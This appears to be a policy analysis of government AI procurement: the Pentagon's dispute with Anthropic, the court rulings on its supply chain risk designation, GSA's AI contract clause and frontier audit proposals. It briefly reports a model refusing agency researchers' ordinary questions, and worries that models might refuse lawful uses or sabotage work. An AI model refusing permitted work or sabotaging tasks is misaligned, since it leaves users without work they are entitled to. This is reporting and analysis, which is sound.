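In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This wording has a counterpart in civilian purchasing.

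The rule probably made it harder for the Pentagon to compromise. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other AI suppliers to ask for one too, just as a price cut for one customer leads others to demand the same.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms from December to early March. By Zvi's account, they had nearly agreed. The Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and a way to override the AI "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon decide that no oversight was appropriate. Anthropic became willing to allow some work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main American law on spying for foreign intelligence. It would not let Claude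 analyse large amounts of public and third-party data on Americans, which the Pentagon insisted on.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

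Lin later found these threats inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was essential. They make more sense as bargaining, because the Pentagon could replace Claude eventually but not quickly. Zvi wrote in early March that Claude was the only language model running on classified networks, and that OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts but their models were not ready.

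Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of their contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

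### Why a ban on contractors is stronger

If the Pentagon had stopped buying, Anthropic would have lost at most $100 million a year on average, about 2% of its 2025 revenue. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

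Hegseth instead relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier from other companies' work as well. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. It lets the defence secretary keep a supplier's products out of sensitive national security systems, including those supplied through contractors. He must first consult purchasing officials and state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress.

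The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and from the subcontracts under them. Agencies had rarely used it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

Extending a purchasing ban to contractors makes sense because an agency that stops buying a compromised chip may still receive it inside another company's product. This reasoning partly applies to a dispute over terms, because the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had to agree to Anthropic's usage policy. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract, Anthropic's prohibitions could still have affected it through a contractor.

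That doesn't justify the ban Hegseth announced on 27 February, which covered even contractors' dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped them from renting computing power to Anthropic and from reselling Claude, and these resales bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott", meaning that the government punished Anthropic by forbidding others to deal with it.

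A customer has much more bargaining power if it can also threaten a supplier's sales to others, as an invented example shows. Suppose Anthropic would give up as much as 30 in profit to keep its two prohibitions, because dropping them would damage its reputation and allow uses it thinks are wrong. If the Pentagon's business brings a profit of 10, Anthropic would rather lose the customer. If the Pentagon can also impose a ban that destroys 200 of profit from other customers, Anthropic would lose 210 by refusing if the ban survived in court. It would then refuse only if it thought the ban had less than a 10% chance of surviving, or if it valued the prohibitions at far more than 30.

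A private company the size of the Pentagon could not do this by itself. Lin concluded that the government had used its power as a sovereign, not as a party to a contract.

### The case for the Pentagon

Congress and the president decide what the military may do, subject to the courts. Voters can replace those officials but not Anthropic's leaders. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military's choices would depend partly on whose product it was using. Michael stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander can't reasonably wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an operation.

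Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses.

The government also argued that it needed to be able to trust the developer because it could not fully inspect the model. Its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*, an Associated Press report published by Fortune). A developer that objects to a use could train its next model to refuse it, and the Pentagon might not find out until the model failed during an operation.

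The undisputed facts weaken this argument considerably. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. A new version could still contain a refusal that testing missed, but other developers could also train one in. A developer that puts its limits in a contract at least gives the customer some warning.

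### The case for Anthropic

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based the limits on how "these particular models behave" and was not questioning the Pentagon's military judgment. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. An aircraft maker can likewise refuse to approve its plane for loads it hasn't tested, even if flying them would be legal. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and that the two prohibitions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude.

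Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is again a question of reliability. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

The reliability arguments would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, and the Pentagon could use its own tests to dispute them. The Pentagon's objection to a private company setting policy is strongest against the argument about inadequate law, because Congress normally decides whether a law needs to be stricter.

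Anthropic could reply that it was only declining to supply the service, and that the Pentagon could buy it from someone else. That argument is persuasive when other suppliers exist, but much less so when only one company's model can do the job, as was nearly the case on classified networks in early March 2026.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The contracts are confidential, so the public knows their terms mainly from the parties' statements. Hegseth's January rule applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI's presumably allows any lawful use. OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had also agreed on a "safety layer". According to Zvi, OpenAI said the Pentagon had changed the contract in its favour.

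Anthropic's contract forbade two uses, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those limits. A contract could instead allow every lawful use while a software safety layer blocks some requests. Which approach gives more protection depends on whether the developer may block a lawful request. Zvi reported that both Anthropic and the Pentagon believed it would be illegal to design safeguards to refuse requests that the "all lawful use" clause allowed. If they were right, OpenAI's safety layer could block only illegal requests and those that other terms of the contract ruled out.

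In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so he was hardly neutral. Without the contract's exact wording, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got real limits.

The suppliers could not easily work together to resist a clause that the Pentagon could demand from all of them. Zvi reported that OpenAI thought antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, along with several technology trade associations, later filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but by then OpenAI had signed.

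### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A company excluded under the 2018 law can take its challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, before Lin in San Francisco.

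Lin provisionally blocked all these measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

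| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (section 4713 of Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Congress defined | An adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | A person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whom the exclusion reaches | Suppliers and contractors for sensitive national security systems | An agency's contractors and subcontractors |
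| Court and date | California trial court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin decided that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, because nothing suggested it would sabotage its model. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, which the government admitted. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote the only justification, a four-page memo, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Lin held that the government had violated the Constitution by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first and by retaliating against it for its speech. She also ruled against eight other agencies that had stopped using Claude, including the State and Treasury departments, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

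Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

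According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority accepted that section 3252 might require a bad motive but decided that the 2018 law did not. An honest supplier could therefore count as a risk if its product might fail to do what the Pentagon needed.

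The majority relied partly on two incidents that Lin considered weak evidence. In one, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software supplier, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection.

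Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent, and wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to be an ABC News report copied by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. As one test of the majority's reading, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk. The majority's reading seems to cover that provider too.

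The two rulings on the statutes are compatible because Congress worded the laws differently, but the courts disagree about free speech. Both agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements and that the Pentagon's action harmed the company. Lin thought those statements were a major reason for the designation, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

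The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of it as a customer, because both came in the same statement. The government's own documents support Lin's view. Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. But Michael also listed the refusal as a reason. A comparison with a developer that had refused quietly would help, but Hegseth said no other supplier had raised the issue.

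The D.C. Circuit also rejected the complaint that Anthropic had received no hearing before the designation. It noted that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute and that Anthropic was able to respond afterwards.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

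On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the request has a better chance than most, partly because of the dissent and the California ruling. The California ruling may help less than the firm suggests, since the majority explained how the two statutes differ. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

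### What the dispute cost

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It told Lin that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. More than 100 large customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

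No outsider has confirmed the total, and Lin's March order limited the damage. As with Windsurf, Anthropic could probably sell much of the freed computing capacity to others, so its lost profit may be much smaller than its lost sales.

The Pentagon liked Claude but had to remove it by 29 September and replace it. In June, Michael said the department had completed about two thirds of the move, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. He said it was installing OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks with minimal disruption. Michael had an incentive to describe the change as easy, and he didn't say how he measured two thirds. But if he is roughly right, even a customer with classified networks can replace most of a model provider's work in a few months.

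The government's interest in Anthropic's newest technology made the break harder to carry out. White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that finds security flaws in software. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

In October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request for a rehearing. They pointed to Mythos as an example of what the government could lose by excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. They also argued that no developer could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. That would apply mainly to developers that want the Pentagon's business or depend on companies that do. Anthropic depended on such companies, including all three of its main cloud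 providers.

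## Public buyers acting together

The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic on its own and could threaten it with a ban. Most public bodies cannot make that threat and have much smaller budgets, so some have tried to bargain together. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has negotiated shared prices for AI models and written a shared contract clause. State and local governments have worked through the GovAI Coalition, a network started by the city of San José, California, that writes documents for its members to put to vendors.

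### Claude for a dollar

US federal agencies used to buy most commercial software through resellers that negotiated separately with each agency. Laura Stanton, who runs the purchasing arm of the General Services Administration (GSA), said in August 2026 that this reduced the government's leverage and could leave agencies with different terms. In April 2025, GSA began negotiating single agreements with software makers for the whole government, under a programme called OneGov. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) reports discounts of up to 90% on widely used software.

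AI providers offered the federal government even lower prices. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI charged the same for ChatGPT, and Google charged $0.47 for Gemini. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At $1 each, 120 orders would have earned the providers $120.

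GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each employee who got access. GSA (2026) doesn't explain how it calculated that figure, but GSA probably compared the offered prices with ordinary prices. If so, the figure overstates what taxpayers saved, because agencies would not have bought these products for 3.5 million people at ordinary prices.

A strong buyer can push a seller down to the lowest price it will accept. Here that price was already close to zero, because the providers expected to gain more from the deal than a dollar. Suppose serving an agency for a year costs a provider 40, and the provider expects to earn an extra 45 from that agency later because the agency's staff will be used to the product. The provider can give the first year away and still come out 5 ahead. Shadid (2025), in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*,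 interpreted the offers as a bid for long-term federal contracts.

The terms of the offers support his view, as all three were due to end on 30 September 2026. Google's distributor told customers that they would then have to renew at a price per user, OpenAI's distributor listed prices by number of users, and Anthropic's distributor gave no renewal price. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, noted that federal purchasing rules warn agencies about below-cost entry prices. She wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", and expected staff to resist changing tools after a year.

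Pooling still mattered, because one agreement gave a provider access to millions of federal employees and three rivals wanted that access. But the near-zero prices mostly reflect how much the providers wanted federal users. The terms GSA gets at renewal are a better test of its bargaining power.

OpenAI was the first to agree to new terms. For 27 months from 1 October 2026, governments get 50% off its charges for text processed, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. That looks more like buyer power, because companies usually have to commit to spending a certain amount to get a discount. It also suggests that Tillipman was too pessimistic, at least about price.

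But an agency that uses $2 million of ChatGPT a year at list price will now pay $1 million instead of $1. Because the discount is a percentage, the agency will also pay more if OpenAI raises its list prices. And OpenAI may still be discounting to win new government customers, since the offer also covers state, local and tribal governments, which were not part of the $1 deals that GSA described for Claude.

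### A clause that contractors must accept

GSA also used its position to set contract terms. On 6 March 2026, a week after the government broke with Anthropic, GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft is dated February, so officials may have written it before the break.

GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order. GSA changes these contracts by sending every holder the same modification at once. The original plan would have given companies 60 days to accept, according to *AI for Government* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Bradley (2026), another law firm, warned that companies that did not accept could lose their contracts. The agencies don't have to agree among themselves or share any costs, which avoids the free-riding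 that would break up a voluntary group of buyers.

After heavy criticism GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, took comments until 3 August, and issued the clause on 28 September.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Clause issued in September | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the work defined in the contract | No reported return to the March wording | Government control over use |
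| Foreign models and components | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of American models free of foreign control | Same preference, with some exemptions for fully open models | National origin |
| Use of government data | No training on it, human access only where strictly necessary | Same, with more controls on human access | No training unless the contract expressly allows it | Control of data |
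| Disclosure | All AI systems within 30 days, plus documents on their logic and biases | All models within 120 days if the contract sets no date; trade secrets exempt | Some reports under other federal rules count | Data security, some safety |
| Termination | Contractor pays to remove the system if it breaches the neutrality rules | Contractor pays only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Payment capped at 25% of the order; government may suspend use at any time | Political neutrality |

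The March licence used nearly the same words as the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the provider's "discretionary policies", but did not require providers to retrain their models or alter their weights. Anthropic could therefore have kept refusals it had trained into Claude, but not a separate filter that blocked lawful requests or a usage policy that prohibited them.

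In June GSA limited the licence to the "specific purposes and scope of work" in each contract and to commercially available features, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Venable's list of licence rights doesn't include the ban on refusals. The clause still overrides any conflicting commercial terms, including usage policies, but a provider that objects to a particular use can now decline to include that use in the contract.

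This was probably GSA's largest concession. Officials may have found it easy to make, because most civilian agencies want help with writing, research and software, uses that providers' policies rarely prohibit.

### Foreign components and open models

The March ban covered any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. Compliance would have been almost impossible, since AI developers everywhere use open-source software and published research from other countries. The June draft allowed such components if they created no security risk or foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

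Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, objected that the June draft would still exclude open-weight models. The draft required contractors to pass duties down to the model's developer, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never deal with the government or see its data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

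GSA largely accepted this. Under the final clause, contractors pass duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors don't have to pass on the foreign control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models released with only their weights don't get this exemption, although their publishers may avoid most duties if they never handle government data.

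The preference for American models leaves a government agency with fewer cheap alternatives to mention when it negotiates with OpenAI or Google. A company that rules out Chinese open-weight models has the same disadvantage.

The clause also requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements. A provider that changed its model to satisfy the European Union's AI Act would presumably have to report it. The clause doesn't forbid such changes, but a provider may have to explain to US officials why it adopted a safety measure for Europe.

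### Data that reveals what the government is doing

All three versions restrict training on government data, a protection business customers usually get anyway. The harder question was how much of the information around each request belongs to the government. If staff at one department asked a model 500 questions about a country's banks in a week, no single question would reveal much, but together they might show that the department was preparing sanctions.

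At a listening session in July, Tillipman suggested protecting records that result from the government's use of the system and reveal how it works, even if only in combination. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause includes a very similar definition. GSA conceded to contractors on improvements to the models, letting them keep "general capability gains" that don't derive from government data or reveal it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

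The limits on human access could make misuse harder to detect. The March draft let a provider's staff look at government data only to provide the service or respond to incidents, and it defined incidents by reference to information-security law, so a suspicious conversation might not qualify. In June GSA added controls to prevent human access, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm's alert. Stolen accounts are a risk here too, but GSA doesn't appear to have proposed anything like the customer-held records that Anthropic worked out with the banks.

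### Political neutrality

An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft therefore required AI to be a neutral tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA dropped the reference to diversity in June and most of the rest in September. Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

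Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement unworkable. But contractors still must give agencies documents about the principles on request. The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that officials could use the phrase to reject a company over content they disliked.

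The executive order is why GSA didn't drop the subject completely. The joint demand came from the president, and agencies probably would not have asked for it themselves. A pooled buyer can negotiate for what its members need, but whoever controls the pool can also use it for their own purposes.

### Suppliers combined too

By the August deadline, GSA had received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make government-wide rules. Palantir also objected to being responsible for models that other companies control. More than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter in July defending open-weight models. Some suppliers warned that they might seek government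 work outside GSA's contracts.

Trade associations wrote much of the detailed response to GSA's proposed contract clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained that most contractors don't own or run the model, but buy it from a provider on standard terms and build something around it. They generally can't stop the provider's staff from reviewing conversations, guarantee that the model is neutral, or force the provider to reveal the steps behind an answer. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when the model provider refused to cooperate.

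PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked GSA to phase the rules in. BSA, a software industry group, argued that most of the duties concerned things only model developers control.

These objections show a weakness in GSA's bargaining power. GSA has leverage over companies that want to keep their federal contracts, but the clause often reaches OpenAI or Anthropic only through a contractor with little leverage over them. A consulting firm that spends $1 million a year on Claude can't make Anthropic change its logging. If the firm can't comply, it will probably remove the AI feature or leave the federal market, with little effect on Anthropic.

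GSA dealt with only part of this problem. The final clause applies only when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature, so it leaves out contractors that merely use AI in their own offices. But a contractor that sells such a system may be responsible for meeting the requirements even when it doesn't control the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The contractor must also make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors.

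A direct agreement avoids the problem. OpenAI's new OneGov deal incorporates GSA's AI terms, so at least one frontier provider has accepted joint government terms directly. The same agreement offers the 50% discount, and GSA's announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI negotiated any exceptions.

The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a change to GSA's usual regulations that officials can apply without waiting for formal rulemaking. Officials can also add the clause to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA intended to include it in an update of the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of comments that gives suppliers another chance to weaken the clause.

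### What GSA asked for on safety

Part of the clause concerns safety in the ordinary sense. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it requires commercially reasonable means of human oversight. If a model takes several steps to answer, such as searching documents first, the system must give the agency a summary of the steps it recorded. Contractors have 72 hours to report security incidents that may affect government data.

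Contractors also have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The government is more likely to learn about a model that the public also uses through this term than through any other. If OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's safeguards for everyone, a contractor that sold it to an agency and knew of the change might have to report it. But the report goes to the contracting officer, who has no duty to tell other customers.

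The government can test models for safety with its own benchmarks, but only as agencies use them. The March draft treated the government's tests and methods as government data, which it had no obligation to share. Such testing might help an agency choose a model, but it is not a frontier audit. None of the published versions requires a frontier audit or any test for dangerous abilities before a model's release.

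In the first section's example, a public buyer would want an audit for itself if it gave even a little weight to harm to outsiders. GSA had enough bargaining power to ask for one but chose other terms, probably in part because the administration wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes eight months in which the government told agencies to adopt AI fast and sort out governance later. Officials writing a purchasing clause also tend to think about what could go wrong inside a contract, such as a leak of government data.

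### The GovAI Coalition

San José started the GovAI Coalition in November 2023, and several hundred state and local agencies have since joined. Members share policies, templates and experience, but each still signs its own contracts.

Two of the templates are for vendors. The AI FactSheet is a standard form on which a vendor describes a system's purpose, training data, performance, known biases and the conditions in which it works badly. The vendor agreement is a set of terms that an agency can attach to a contract, on matters such as human oversight and the use of the agency's data. Both are mainly about whether a system will work properly for the agency and the people it serves, rather than its national origin or political neutrality.

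It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has signed the agreement or completed a fact sheet for a general-purpose model. The fact sheet suits narrower products better. A company that sells software for detecting potholes can state how often the software finds them and that it works poorly in the rain. OpenAI can't give one accuracy figure for everything a city might ask ChatGPT, and it already publishes system cards, its own reports on how it tested each model. The vendors most likely to complete the fact sheet are therefore companies that build products on frontier models, and they may not know much about the models' training data.

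The coalition has little power to impose its terms. A provider that rejects one city's terms loses only that city's business, and coalition members have not promised to refuse vendors that don't sign. A small vendor may still adopt the coalition's documents voluntarily, because a company that sells to 200 cities would rather fill in one form than answer 200 questionnaires. That advantage would disappear if many members changed the template.

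Joining was easy because members give up almost nothing. Cities don't compete for customers, so they can share draft contracts freely, and a small town gets a contract it could not have paid a lawyer to write. Requiring members to buy together would be much harder, because they have different budgets, laws and deadlines.

Cities that buy through OpenAI's agreement with GSA now get the 50% discount without a minimum order, which the coalition may not be able to offer. The agreement also comes with GSA's terms, so these cities may have less reason to spend effort on the coalition's terms.

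### Private companies

The closest private equivalent is the group of banks that worked with Anthropic on data retention through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk. The banks had similar needs because they have similar duties to protect clients' information, and Anthropic wanted one system that would satisfy them all. The group sought control over data and, like San José's coalition, shaped terms without pooling its members' spending.

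American hospitals already buy drugs and supplies through group purchasing organisations, so a private group that negotiates AI prices and terms would not be new. Competing companies would have to be more careful than cities, because competition law limits what they can agree about their purchases. A large bank might also prefer to keep a good discount to itself.

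## Whether customers and insurers require safety audits

Apple, the banks that negotiated with Anthropic and the agency that buys for the US government were large enough to ask for a frontier audit, but their published terms don't require one. Some researchers think customers like these, with help from insurers, could still make such audits a normal condition of business.

### How the market is supposed to produce audits

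*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors regularly examine frontier developers from the inside. The auditors would verify each developer's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

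At present, a careful developer and a careless one can make the same claims about safety. Customers can't tell them apart, so the careful developer spends more and gains little, a problem economists call adverse selection. A credible audit would let the careful developer prove its claims and win over cautious customers such as hospitals and ministries.

Customers would also benefit, because they could all rely on one audit instead of each investigating the model. A company sued after an accident could show that it had relied on a recognised outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues want governments to lead by requiring an audit before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence.

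A year earlier, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) made a broader version of this case in *AI Governance through Markets*. They list four ways markets can govern AI: insurance, auditing, purchasing standards, and investors' checks before investing. They start from the premise that companies hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure its risks, so reducing that uncertainty helps sell more AI.

The 2026 proposal has several co-authors who work for organisations that could do or use such audits, including the testing groups METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and an insurance start-up called the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work well, but they would also benefit if customers began to demand it. They acknowledge that customers can't influence every developer. Safe Superintelligence, for example, doesn't put sales to companies first, so corporate customers have no leverage over it.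 Tomei and colleagues also say that markets alone can't adequately protect society.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

At AAL-1, the auditor gets access to several versions of the model through an ordinary API. It can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, read the model's written reasoning and see a few internal documents. It then tries to get the model to produce working attack code. If the auditor fails, it can report that it found no such ability in three weeks, but it has to rely on the developer's account of most other things, such as how the model was trained.

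An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, checks that customers are getting the model the developer tested, reads the records of the decision to release the model, and interviews staff in different departments. An audit like this might well have caught Microsoft's 2022 trial of GPT-4 in India, which began before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed it.

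An AAL-3 auditor has full access to every model for several years and can investigate anything that worries it. It follows major decisions as they happen and tracks how the developer uses its computers, so that it would notice an undisclosed large training run. At AAL-4, several separate teams assume that the developer is trying to deceive them. They inspect buildings without warning and use logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues have in mind situations like arms control, such as the United States and China needing to verify each other's promises about AI.

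| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the developer hides |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
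| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat, and tampered chips |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be possible by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

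In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The review has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits.

Higher-level audits would be more useful to a customer than their prices suggest, because an audit of one product can be accurate but misleading. A developer runs many models at once, and the riskiest may be one it hasn't released. The audited product can also change within days if the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change.

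### The certificates customers already ask for

Companies that buy software have for years asked suppliers for outside checks, usually of security. Large AI providers have passed several of these.

| Check | What the outside assessor confirms | What it covers of the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm reports on controls for security and, if the supplier chooses, for availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy | Part of information security |
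| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company has a working system for finding and treating information-security risks | Part of information security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a working system for managing its AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and assessments of how AI affects people | Procedures that might touch all four, but no required test of any |

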